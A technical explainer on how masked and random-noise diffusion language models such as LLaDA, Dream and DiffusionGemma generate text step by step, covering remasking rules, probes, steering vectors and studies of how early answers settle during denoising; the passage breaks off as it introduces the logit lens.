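# Reading and steering diffusion language models between denoising steps

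## How a diffusion language model writes, and what can be read or changed at each step

A diffusion language model writes by repairing a corrupted draft of the whole response over several passes. The name comes from image generation, where a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it on each pass until a picture remains. The most common version for text, the masked diffusion language model, starts with a row of placeholders called mask tokens and replaces them with text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

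Nearly all leading chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, based only on the tokens before it. Diffusion language models appeal to developers mainly because they can produce many tokens in one pass. For researchers, the appeal is that a single pass over an empty response already predicts every token of the answer, including the last. Researchers can also stop the process between any two passes, examine and change the network's internal vectors, and then let it continue.

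### Masking and unmasking

Training starts by damaging ordinary text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, set out the recipe for LLaDA, an open model with eight billion parameters. For each training text they draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, then replace every token by the mask, independently, with probability $t$. The network receives the damaged text and returns, for each masked position, a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The loss penalises low probability on the words that really stood there:

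$$\ell = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ is the damaged version, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns. The sum runs over the masked positions only, so visible words add nothing to the loss. Suppose an eight-token text has two tokens masked at $t = 0.25$. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the negative logarithms add up to 0.92, and dividing by 0.25 gives a loss of about 3.7. The division compensates for the small number of scored positions in a lightly masked text. Averaged over all values of $t$ and all ways of placing the masks, the loss is an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimizes directly. To fine-tune on questions and answers, Nie and colleagues kept this loss and masked only tokens in the response.

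Older masked models such as BERT hid a fixed share of each text during training. LLaDA's training varies that share over the whole range, so it covers every stage of writing, from a blank response to one with a single gap. Nie and colleagues do not give the network the masking level $t$, because the correct distribution for the missing words, given the visible ones, does not depend on it. Any information inside the network about how complete the response is must therefore come from the tokens.

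To answer a prompt, the sampler (the program that runs the network and picks tokens) appends $L$ masks to it and runs the network over the whole sequence. It takes a word for every masked position, keeps some of these words and turns the rest back into masks. One such round is a denoising step, and to commit a token is to keep it for good. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, measure denoising progress as the share of response tokens already unmasked:

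$$\tau_k = 1-\frac{|\mathcal{M}(x_k)|}{L}$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x_k)$ is the set of positions still masked at step $k$. It runs from 0 to 1, while LLaDA's $t$ runs down from 1 to 0, and on average $\tau = 1 - t$. The user fixes $L$ in advance. If the answer is shorter, the model fills the spare positions with end-of-text markers, which the sampler later strips. Those markers count towards τ, so a short answer in a long response can reach a high τ mostly through padding.

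### Eight tokens in four steps

Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens?" and the model writes an eight-token response in four steps, committing two tokens at each step. The text changes as follows, with a square for each mask.

```
before step 1:  □    □    □   □   □   □   □    □
before step 2:  □    has  □   □   □   □   □    pens
before step 3:  Tom  has  □   □   □   =   □    pens
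before step 4:  Tom  has  □   ×   □   =   12   pens
after step 4:   Tom  has  3   ×   4   =   12   pens
```

The next table shows the two most likely words at each position, with invented probabilities. A real distribution covers the whole vocabulary, which has 126,464 entries in LLaDA. Bold marks the tokens the sampler commits.

| Position | Step 1 (τ = 0) | Step 2 (τ = 0.25) | Step 3 (τ = 0.5) | Step 4 (τ = 0.75) |
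|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom (0.62), He (0.21) | **Tom (0.78)**, He (0.15) | fixed | fixed |
| 2 | **has (0.71)**, owns (0.09) | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| 3 | 3 (0.48), 12 (0.30) | 3 (0.57), 4 (0.22) | 3 (0.72), 4 (0.24) | **3 (0.86)**, 4 (0.13) |
| 4 | × (0.41), boxes (0.27) | × (0.55), + (0.18) | **× (0.93)**, + (0.04) | fixed |
| 5 | 4 (0.52), 3 (0.16) | 4 (0.63), 3 (0.19) | 4 (0.75), 3 (0.20) | **4 (0.88)**, 3 (0.12) |
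| 6 | = (0.44), of (0.17) | **= (0.81)**, of (0.05) | fixed | fixed |
| 7 | 7 (0.38), 12 (0.35) | 12 (0.74), 7 (0.12) | **12 (0.91)**, 7 (0.03) | fixed |
| 8 | **pens (0.83)**, total (0.04) | fixed | fixed | fixed |

The top prediction at position 7 is first 7, the sum of the two numbers. It changes to 12 at the second step, one step before the sampler commits it, and then stays the same. The last step shows a weakness of the method, because the network predicts positions 3 and 5 in the same pass and neither prediction can depend on the word chosen for the other. LLaDA's sampler takes the most likely word at each position, which works here. A sampler that drew words at random in proportion to these probabilities would end with "4 × 4 = 12" or "3 × 3 = 12" about 22% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), such uncoordinated choices can produce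 local inconsistencies and clashing grammar. Running more steps and committing fewer tokens at each reduces the problem but slows generation.

### Which predictions survive a step

The remasking rule decides which predictions the sampler keeps. In the example it kept the most confident ones. According to the theory of masked diffusion, the sampler should instead choose at random, turning each new prediction back into a mask with probability $s/t$ as it moves from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$. With four steps these probabilities are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so on average 6, 4, 2 and finally 0 of the eight positions are still masked after each step. Under this random rule, the wrong 7 at position 7 would have had a one-in-four chance of being kept after the first step, and if kept, it would have stayed in the answer.

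The lowest-confidence rule leaves the same number of positions masked but chooses those with the lowest confidence. The pseudocode in Nie and colleagues' paper inverts this count; the sampler must remask $L \cdot s$ positions, not $L(1-s)$. Neither rule remasks a token committed at an earlier step.

The third ingredient is the block, a stretch of the response that the sampler denoises completely before starting the next. In LLaDA, later blocks stay in the input as masks. The network still computes predictions for their positions, but the sampler commits none of them until it reaches their block. Nie and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 512-token responses and 256 steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

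| Remasking rule | LLaDA 8B Base | LLaDA 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Lowest confidence | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Lowest confidence, in blocks of 32 tokens | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The fall to 12.9 happens because the developers padded short answers with end-of-text markers when fine-tuning the instruct version. Without blocks, the lowest-confidence rule then fills the response with far too many of these markers. The collapse may not happen on every task, since the same team used the lowest-confidence rule without blocks when running the instruct model on Math, MMLU-pro and ARC-C. On GSM8K, they used blocks of only eight tokens.

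Any claim about when something happens during denoising depends on these settings. With blocks of eight, the model writes nearly left to right and cannot commit the end of the answer early, whatever the network predicts. Progress alone is not enough to distinguish the settings. For example, blocks of four would produce "Tom has 3 ×" followed by four masks, which has τ = 0.5, but the scattered text before step 3 above also has τ = 0.5.

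### LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma

LLaDA 8B is a 2025 model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. It has 8.02 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its hidden states, the vectors the network computes for each position after each layer, have 4,096 entries. Meta's autoregressive Llama 3 8B has the same depth and width. The main structural difference is that LLaDA's attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, has no causal mask, the restriction that stops positions in an autoregressive model from drawing on later ones. Rulli and colleagues use a later version, LLaDA-1.5, which also has 32 layers.

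Dream 7B followed in April 2025 from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights and 28-layer design of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training on 580 billion tokens with a masked diffusion loss. An autoregressive model uses the hidden state at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$. Dream keeps that offset, so the state from which it predicts a masked word is one position to the word's left. Dream's sampler lets the user set the decoding order anywhere between strictly left to right and fully random.

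DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is much larger and works differently. It too began as an autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.85 billion are active for any one token. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens, which its developers call canvases, and a canvas starts as a row of random words from the vocabulary, with no masks at all. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, describe the two kinds of noise by their transition matrices, tables of the probability that one token turns into another in a single step of corruption:

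$$Q_{\text{mask}}=(1-\beta)I+\beta\,\mathbf{1}e_m^\top \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{random}}=(1-\beta)I+\tfrac{\beta}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here β is the chance of corruption, $K$ the size of the vocabulary, and $e_m$ the vector that picks out the mask. With mask noise, a word either stays or becomes a mask, and a mask never turns back. In reverse, a mask can therefore become a word, but a word can never change again. With random noise, any word can turn into any other, so the reverse process can revise a word at any step.

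At each step, DiffusionGemma's sampler ranks all 256 positions in the canvas, the block of text it is writing, by entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted distribution is. It accepts tokens from the lowest entropy upwards until their total entropy reaches 0.1, and replaces all the others with new random tokens. The next step ranks every position again, including those already accepted, so tokens become final only when the canvas is complete. Earlier canvases stay frozen. The sampler stops when the top predictions repeat from one step to the next and the average entropy is at most 0.005, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. Google DeepMind reports a speed of about 1,500 tokens a second on one graphics processor but lower quality, with a score of 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 82.3% for the original Gemma 4.

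Because there are no masks to count, τ has no direct equivalent in DiffusionGemma. (The τ in its technical report is a sampling temperature.)

### What a step leaves open to inspection

At every denoising step, we can read the partial text, the output distributions and the hidden states. The partial text is directly readable in LLaDA and Dream, but in DiffusionGemma it mixes accepted words with random ones, which can be told apart only with the sampler's records. The output distributions, shown in the table above, contain more information than the text. After the first step of the example, the text holds only "has" and "pens", but the distribution at position 7 is already split between 7 and 12. The hidden state at step $k$, layer $l$ and position $j$ is written $h_{k,l}^{\,j}$. In LLaDA, the eight-token answer produces 8 positions × 32 layers × 4 steps = 1,024 of these vectors, while an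 autoregressive model of the same depth would produce 256.

Nobody can read a list of 4,096 numbers directly, so researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts some property from hidden states. To test whether a layer holds information about sentiment, one could collect hidden states from film reviews with known verdicts and fit a linear probe,

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

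where $w$ is a learned list of weights, $b$ a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, to be read as the probability that the review is favourable. The property can also be a quantity. Rulli and colleagues fit a small neural network $\phi_l$ for each layer $l$ to predict progress from a single hidden state, by minimising the average of $(\tau_k-\phi_l(h_{k,l}^{\,j}))^2$. A probe that does well on new examples shows that the information is in the vector. It does not show that the network uses it, and a flexible probe may even compute the property itself from ingredients that the network never combines.

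To find out whether a direction matters one has to change it and watch the output. The usual way to find a candidate is the difference in means. Let $D^+$ be a set of favourable reviews and $D^-$ a set of hostile ones. Then

$$\mu_{+}=\mathbb{E}_{p\in D^{+}}[h(p)],\qquad \mu_{-}=\mathbb{E}_{p\in D^{-}}[h(p)],\qquad \hat v=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert}$$

Averaging reduces the effect of details that vary between reviews, such as the film or the length, and subtraction cancels what the two sets share. The result is a steering vector, scaled here to length 1. A single pair of contrasting examples can be enough. According to *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025), Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that a contrast such as "love" against "hate" can shift the sentiment of an autoregressive model's output.

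There are two ways to apply the vector during generation. One adds it, with a strength α that the researcher chooses, and the other projects it out, which removes whatever component the hidden state has along it:

$$h'=h+\alpha\hat v \qquad\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between adding a direction and projecting it out. Suppose the favourable mean is (4, 3) and the hostile mean is (1, −1). Subtracting the hostile mean from the favourable one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along this direction. Adding with α = 5 moves the state to (5, 5) and raises the component to 7. Projecting out moves it to (0.8, −0.6), where the component is zero. A component of zero is not necessarily neutral. Here the favourable mean has a component of 4.8 and the hostile mean −0.2, so projecting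 out leaves the state close to the hostile mean along this direction. The effect of removing a direction depends on where the two groups lie along it, so it is worth checking their positions before interpreting the result as the absence of a concept.

The added vector can also vary from step to step. Rulli and colleagues average the hidden states at each level of progress and swap one average for another,

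$$\tilde h_{k,l}^{\,j}=h_{k,l}^{\,j}-\mu_{k,l}+\mu_{\hat k,l}$$

so that a state from step $k$ takes on the average traits of a state from step $\hat k$. Since almost any large push disturbs the output, they compare the result with random vectors of the same length.

### Why methods for left-to-right models need rethinking

An autoregressive model computes the hidden states of a position once and stores what later tokens need from them, so a change made at one token goes on influencing all that follow. LLaDA and Dream, with their standard samplers, recompute every position at every step, and only the partial text passes from one step to the next. If a researcher steers the first step and the sampler still commits the same tokens, the second step proceeds as though nothing had happened. If the push changes one committed token, that change is permanent. This is why the choice of steps becomes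 part of the method, alongside the choice of layers and positions. (DiffusionGemma is an exception, since it feeds its previous predictions back in as an extra input.)

The role of a position's hidden state also changes during denoising. While position 7 is masked, its hidden state helps predict the missing word. Once the sampler has committed "12" there, the state represents a word already in the text. Averaging hidden states over all steps, or training one probe on all of them, mixes the two roles unless the researcher separates masked from unmasked positions.

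In an autoregressive model, only the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, so researchers usually take steering vectors from there. In LLaDA and Dream, every prompt token attends to every other and to the response. The prompt's hidden states therefore shift as the answer fills in, and a token before the question can carry information about it. For this reason, Shnaidman and colleagues tested positions on both sides of the user's request as sources for a vector. They computed their vectors from one pass over the prompt alone, then applied the chosen one at every layer, position and step, assuming that a direction found without any masks would mean the same thing in a sequence full of them. DiffusionGemma encodes the prompt once, left to right, so only the last prompt token can draw on all of it, as in an autoregressive model. The canvas can draw on the prompt, but not the reverse.

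## How early the answer settles

In the pens example, "12" became the top prediction at position 7 one step before the sampler committed it. The prediction had settled, meaning that it no longer changed from one step to the next. In a response of several hundred tokens, an answer could settle long before the sampler commits it. The steps in between might then be unnecessary, and developers could save time by skipping them. Anyone reading the model's predictions could also see the answer while most of the text is still blank.

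### The first match

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured how soon the right answer appears in LLaDA 8B's predictions. At every step they recorded the top prediction for each position, whether or not the sampler kept it, and noted when these predictions first matched the tokens of the correct answer. They used questions from GSM8K and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, and counted only those where the final output contained the correct answer.

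The table gives the share of the counted GSM8K questions that had matched by each point, for responses of 256 tokens.

| Sampler | By a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Lowest confidence, blocks of 32, with a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, a single block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The suffix is a short cue such as "Answer:". Li and colleagues place it near the end of the blank response, followed by masks for the result. Because every position attends to every other, the network can use the cue from the first step to determine where the answer belongs and what form it takes, though the cue gives no information about the answer itself. Under random remasking, adding the suffix raised the quarter-way figure from 88.5% to 94.6%.

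The abstract reports that up to 97% of GSM8K questions and 99% of MMLU questions "can be decoded correctly using only half of the refinement steps". Both figures come from random remasking. The GSM8K figure is 24.2% with lowest-confidence remasking and blocks of 32, which is close to how people usually run LLaDA on this test.

### What the 97% measures

The two samplers differ in block length as well as in remasking rule, and block length alone could produce much of the gap. Li and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K at one token per step, so with blocks of 32, the sampler spends the first half of its steps, 128 in all, on the first 128 tokens. By then it has not reached the block containing an answer at token 150, but it has finished a 100-token solution, including the answer. Some of the 24.2% may therefore be short solutions.

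Random remasking without blocks has the opposite effect. By halfway, the sampler has committed a random half of all positions. A committed token never changes, and the count includes only questions that end correctly, so any answer committed by then already matches. This applies to nearly half of one-token answers, however poorly the network can predict them. The share is somewhat below half because early commitments are more often wrong, and the count excludes those. Half of the working is also visible to the network. A GSM8K solution often repeats its result, for example at the end of the calculation, in a concluding sentence and in the answer line. With three mentions, the chance that the sampler has committed at least one by halfway is $1-(1/2)^3$, or 87.5%, and the network can copy from any of them.

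At the quarter mark, the same calculation gives $1-(3/4)^3$, about 58%, so these effects do not explain all of the 88.5% that Li and colleagues measured. The rest has to come from predictions based on the question and scattered fragments of working, or from brief matches that did not last.

The measure records the first match even if a later step undoes it, so some matches may be brief. The risk is greater on MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters. A prediction that changed at random among the letters would be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time. The 99% for MMLU is therefore weak evidence that the network had found the answer by halfway.

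The percentages cover only the questions the model answered correctly. In a separate GSM8K test by Li and colleagues, the model got 63.8% of questions right with the random rule, under which right answers appear earliest, and 71.3% with the lowest-confidence rule. If accuracy was similar in the main measurement, 97.2% applies to about two thirds of the questions.

Running the sampler with fewer steps and scoring every question is a simpler check that avoids the selection. LLaDA scored 77.1% on GSM8K with 256 steps, 76.2% with 128, 58.8% with 64 and 22.5% with 32. This shows that the sampler can commit two tokens at a time with little loss of accuracy on this test, but not that the answer is fixed halfway through an ordinary run.

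### Prophet

Li and colleagues turned their observation into a stopping rule called Prophet. It needs no training. At each step it looks at the positions reserved for the answer and takes the two highest logits at each. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a word before the scores become probabilities. The difference between the top two is the confidence gap, and Prophet averages it over the answer region $A$:

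$$g_i = L_i^{(1)} - L_i^{(2)},\qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A} g_i,\qquad \text{stop if } \bar g\ge\theta(p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of steps already taken, and the threshold θ falls as $p$ rises. For GSM8K, θ is 8.0 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the middle third and 3.5 in the last. A gap of $g$ means the top word is $e^{g}$ times as probable as the runner-up, so these thresholds correspond to ratios of about 3,000, 150 and 33. When the rule is met, the sampler fills every remaining mask with its current top prediction and stops.

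Suppose the answer region has three positions and the sampler has taken 110 of 256 steps. Then $p$ = 0.43 and the threshold is 5.0.

| Position | Top logit | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

The average gap is 5.33, so Prophet stops and saves 146 steps. At step 70 the threshold would have been 8.0, so the same gaps would not have stopped the run. Position 2 would not pass by itself, since its top word is only about 25 times as likely as the runner-up, but the rule checks only the average. It also ignores the working before the answer. At one token per step, 146 positions are still masked when the run stops, and the sampler fills them all in a single pass, choosing each token without seeing the other new ones.

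On GSM8K, Prophet cut LLaDA's average from 256 steps to about 160 and scored 77.9%, against 77.1% for the full run. Dream scored 75.2% with 1.71 times fewer steps, against 75.3% for its full run. The largest saving was on Sudoku, where Dream kept its 89.0% with 3.4 times fewer steps. The smallest was on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where LLaDA kept its 30.5% with only 1.2 times fewer steps. LLaDA lost 3.3 points on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Even on GSM8K, where the rule works well, LLaDA still used more than 60% of its steps, a much smaller saving than one might expect from the 97%.

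*Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for Prophet, which it ran as a baseline on GSM8K. Dream's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.6% and LLaDA's from 74.5% to 64.4%, with about 2.8 times fewer steps. These runs used thresholds of 7.5, 5.0 and 2.5, which Li and colleagues give as their general setting, but the detailed list in Li and colleagues' paper has stricter thresholds of 8.0, 5.0 and 3.5 for GSM8K. The looser thresholds explain why the reruns stopped sooner, and probably explain some of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the rule as robust because a threshold that changed in a straight line from 8.0 to 3.5 did about as well as the three stages, but this tested only the shape of the schedule, not the effect of raising or lowering all the thresholds.

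Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, tried Prophet on ten tests that included translation and summarising. The run was 11.6 times shorter, but the average score of the instruction-tuned Dream dropped from 58.2 to 41.2. They attribute the drop to Prophet's reliance on a small answer region, where confidence can jump while the rest of a long text is unfinished. Their own rule averages the confidence gap over the whole response and lowers the threshold smoothly from 7.5 to 2.5. It kept the average score at 58.2 with 3.8 times fewer steps. On Dream Base it saved only about 5% of the steps, because the base model's predictions stay uncertain for longer. This suggests that, at least in Dream, early settling depends heavily on instruction tuning.

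Prophet, which stops decoding early, improved accuracy most where ordinary decoding does badly. With blocks of 128 tokens, LLaDA scored 33.1% on GSM8K with the full run and 52.2% with Prophet, so the later steps must have been turning right answers into wrong ones.

### Right answers that disappear

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, measured how often this happens and called it temporal oscillation. The network's top predictions at each step form a complete draft of the response, so the team could extract an answer from every draft and grade it. They compared the share of questions that the final draft got right with the share that at least one draft got right. Each pair below gives the final rate, then the "ever right" rate, in percent. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, MATH500 contains harder competition problems, and Countdown asks for an expression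 that reaches a target from a few given numbers.

| Test | LLaDA 8B Instruct, 128 tokens | LLaDA 8B Instruct, 512 tokens | LLaDA-1.5, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5 / 80.5 | 78.2 / 80.3 | 69.8 / 81.5 |
| MATH500 | 27.4 / 40.2 | 35.8 / 47.2 | 29.0 / 39.8 |
| SVAMP | 84.0 / 91.3 | 84.7 / 86.7 | 85.3 / 90.7 |
| Countdown | 20.3 / 28.1 | 16.4 / 21.1 | 21.5 / 30.5 |

In the shortest setting, LLaDA ends with a wrong answer on about 15% of the GSM8K questions it gets right at some point during denoising, and on nearly a third of such questions in MATH500. With 512 tokens, the share falls almost to zero on GSM8K but remains large on MATH500.

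LLaDA's sampler never changes a token that it has committed, but a draft's right answer can still be lost because drafts include predictions for positions that are still masked. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the draft at step 55 of 64 has the right answer, 25, but the final text has 2. Until the sampler commits the answer, each word of working it commits can change the predicted answer, and a bad word can make a right prediction wrong.

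The same thing happens without blocks. He, Renz and colleagues (2025, *MDPO*) ran LLaDA on responses of 512 tokens in 256 steps and called the effect over-denoising. On MATH-500, the final answer was right for 18.2% of questions, and another 9.8% had a right answer at some intermediate step but a wrong one at the end. On Countdown the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%. Right answers at intermediate steps came in short spans, often several in one run. Without blocks, they tended to appear in a burst near the start and then fade, while with blocks they were spread more evenly but broke up into even more spans. Both teams tested only LLaDA models, so their rates may not hold for Dream.

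Temporal oscillation and early convergence describe the same runs. Li and colleagues look only at questions that end correctly and find the first draft that had the right answer. Wang and colleagues include all questions, so they also count right answers that were later lost. The early match rate and the loss rate can therefore both be high, and neither shows that the network "had" the answer in any lasting sense. The "ever right" rate will also include some lucky hits, because a run with 64 drafts gives the model up to 64 tries.

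Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by voting across the drafts of a single run. On GSM8K at 256 tokens, counting every draft equally lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, because the early drafts are poor. Counting the last draft well over a hundred times as much as the first raised accuracy to 78.7%, compared with an "ever right" rate of 85.2%. The average gain over all tests was about 1.5 points. Most of the gap can't be closed without already knowing the answer.

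He and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampler. The standard rule freezes a token as soon as it is among the most confident at one step, even if its confidence is low, as it often is early on. Their alternative, running confidence remasking, records the highest confidence each position has reached and masks the positions with the lowest records, so the sampler can withdraw a weak early token. Without blocks, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 38.7% to 45.7% and on MATH-500 by one point. In one Countdown setting with blocks of 128, accuracy fell by more than three points. Frozen early mistakes are therefore part of the problem, but they seem to be a small part on MATH-500.

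Training helps more. He and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with rewards for the answers at intermediate steps, using only the roughly 10% of training questions on which the original model had overwritten a right answer. Countdown accuracy without blocks rose to 71.1%, and MATH-500 accuracy to 26.2%. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping the same answer from draft to draft, without telling it which answers were right. Countdown accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 points, but the "ever right" rate was still above the final rate.

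All of this requires a run that starts from masks. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a model editing a finished program in place has no such sequence of drafts to read.

### When single tokens stop changing

An answer is only a few tokens among many, and the other tokens settle at different speeds. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, each 10 to 25 tokens long, and had LLaDA 8B Base fill the gaps in 32 steps. For each gap, Lu found the earliest step after which the prediction never changed again, which is a stricter measure than the first match. Numbers settled earliest, after 3.4 steps on average. Nouns took 4.1, verbs 4.5, and function words such as "the" and "of" 4.9, about the same as punctuation.

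These differences are small compared with the 32 steps of the run. The averages also come from texts with about nine gaps each and most of the words already in place, which is much easier than writing from a blank response. Grammar words did not settle first even though they are so common, perhaps because the right "the" or "of" depends on which content words end up around it.

Lu also checked how often tokens that settle early match the original Wikipedia word. Tokens that settled at the first step matched about 62% of the time, compared with about 30% for those that settled between steps 5 and 9 and just under half for those that settled later. A prediction that never changes can therefore still be wrong, although some of the mismatched words may be reasonable alternatives.

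Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026), in *CAI-DLLM*, asked whether one can tell at the first step which tokens will take long to settle. They ran LLaDA 8B Instruct on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with 256 tokens in blocks of 64. They called a token stable once its top prediction had stayed the same for three steps in a row, though it could still change afterwards. Tokens to which the network gave a probability above 0.5 at the first step became stable after about five steps, while those below 0.25 took 30 to 50. Tokens in the first half of a block were also committed on average 37% faster than those in its last quarter.

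The same experiment measured how far the hidden states move between steps. For layer $l$ and step $k$, the drift is the size of the change relative to the size of the previous state:

$$D_{k,l}=\frac{\lVert h_{k,l}-h_{k-1,l}\rVert}{\lVert h_{k-1,l}\rVert}$$

Hidden states drifted about 2 to 3% per step in the first nine layers and 6 to 14% in layers 17 to 31. The sampler replaces only a few masks at each step, so nearly all the input stays the same. The early layers stay close to that input, which probably explains much of their low drift. The deeper layers mix in information from the whole sequence, so a few new words can change their hidden states at every position. But a hidden state can shift a long way without changing the top predicted word. Developers can therefore use drift to find computations they might reuse from the previous step, but it is a poor guide to when the answer settles.

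Kohut and colleagues' method, JoT, applies a stopping rule to each token separately. It divides the probability of the top candidate by that of the runner-up and commits the token when the ratio passes a threshold. For Dream, the threshold is 90 in the middle of a masked stretch and falls as committed tokens get closer. If the text on one side is complete and the other side is still masked, the threshold is about 45. If both sides are complete for eight positions, it reaches 1, so any prediction passes.

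They also worked out how often such an early commitment should go wrong. Suppose that the network's probabilities are correct and that the true word is one of the top two. At a ratio of τ or more, the runner-up then holds at most $1/(1+\tau)$ of the probability that the two share. To overtake, its share has to reach one half. Correct probabilities move like a gambler's money in a fair game, with no predictable drift up or down, and in a fair game the chance of ever multiplying your stake by some factor is at most one over that factor. So the chance that the runner-up ever catches up is at most

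$$\frac{1/(1+\tau)}{1/2}=\frac{2}{1+\tau}$$

Here τ is the threshold on the ratio, not denoising progress. With τ = 90, the bound is 2.2% per token, or at most 5.6 reversals in a 256-token response. With τ = 1 and a gap with words on both sides, the bound is 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

With JoT, Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.1% to 78.8% using 5.5 times fewer steps, and LLaDA's fell from 74.5% to 73.4% using 3.75 times fewer. JoT and the full run gave the same final answer on 87.4% of a sample of 500 GSM8K questions. These results are much better than those the same team got from Prophet, though the team chose the thresholds on the test questions. The errors that remained at high thresholds typically came from a single token that the model confidently got wrong at a key step in the working, such as "×2" where the solution needed "/2".

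The argument is weak because it assumes that the probabilities are correct. In Lu's experiment, the average difference between LLaDA's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 at the start and 0.41 from about the middle of the run. Tokens that ended up wrong had an average final confidence of 0.82. Lu studied a base model on Wikipedia text, while Kohut and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models on test questions, so the size of the error may differ. But a higher threshold cannot correct misplaced confidence. Kohut and colleagues found this too, since raising Dream's threshold from 120 to 150 brought no further gain on GSM8K.

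Another way to find out when the text settles is to disturb it and see what changes. Lu masked 20% of the tokens again at a chosen step and let the run continue. Accuracy fell most, by about 11 points, when Lu did this at steps 15 to 18, but almost all of the loss was at the remasked positions. At step 2 the loss was only about 3 points, and nearly all of it was at other positions. One token can still redirect the rest of the text early in a run, but later the damage mostly stays at the token that was changed. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports a matching pattern for complete responses to 100 prompts, where early disturbances changed the meaning and late ones mostly changed the wording.

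### Before the last step, or before the reasoning

An answer can settle early in two senses. It may settle before the last step of the run, which matters for speed, or before the sampler has written the working that is supposed to lead to it. Only the second suggests that at least part of the written reasoning did not contribute to the answer.

Recording three steps for each question separates two kinds of early answer: the step at which the answer settles, the step at which the sampler commits the last piece of working the answer needs, and the final step. An answer that settles between the second and the third has followed its reasoning in the ordinary way, and the remaining steps only fill in closing remarks or padding. This can easily happen in a 256-token response to a question that needs 100 tokens. An answer that settles before the working is complete is more unusual. LLaDA passes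 only committed text from one step to the next, so the network must have produced that answer from the question and the words committed so far, with the rest of the calculation done inside a single pass or not at all.

Li and colleagues show one such case, a question asking how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. Halfway through the run, the draft already ends with "The answer is 3", while masks still cover the place where the finished text will have "2 / 2 = 1". But the draft also restates both facts from the question and has "3 bolts" right after the masks, and a network of this size can surely do the calculation in a single pass. Li and colleagues also report that answer tokens changed less often and settled sooner than the tokens of the working, which fits this example but doesn't show how common such cases are.

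The row with the suffix is the best evidence in their data. With the suffix, the answer has a fixed place at the end of the response, and the sampler works from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens. After a quarter of the steps it has committed only 64 tokens, but in 59.7% of the counted questions the right answer had already been the top prediction in its place at the end. The full solution to the robe question is about a hundred words long, so for questions like that one, the network was often predicting the answer while a good part of the working was still unwritten. A few of those matches will have been lucky or short-lived.

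The results on Countdown are similar. After the training by He and colleagues, LLaDA stopped writing out its attempts and answered directly in fewer than ten steps, with much higher accuracy. This result is harder to interpret, though, because a Countdown answer is an arithmetic expression and so contains its own working.

On the coding benchmark HumanEval, by contrast, the answer region is the whole function body, so there is no separate reasoning for the answer to settle before. Prophet saved LLaDA the least on this benchmark.

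The reruns of Prophet, which count every question, give a rough idea of how many answers depend on text that comes later. In the test by Kohut and colleagues, Prophet stopped LLaDA after an average of about 93 of 256 steps, with about the first three blocks written. LLaDA scored 64.4% when stopped early and 74.5% in the full run. When it stopped, the network already had most of the answers it would get right, but about one in seven still needed more text, or at least more steps.

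## Turning intermediate vectors back into words

Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues read early answers from the network's last layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary anyway. The earlier layers also produce a hidden state for every position at every step, but without word scores. The logit lens produces scores for them by applying the network's final word-prediction matrix to an earlier hidden state:

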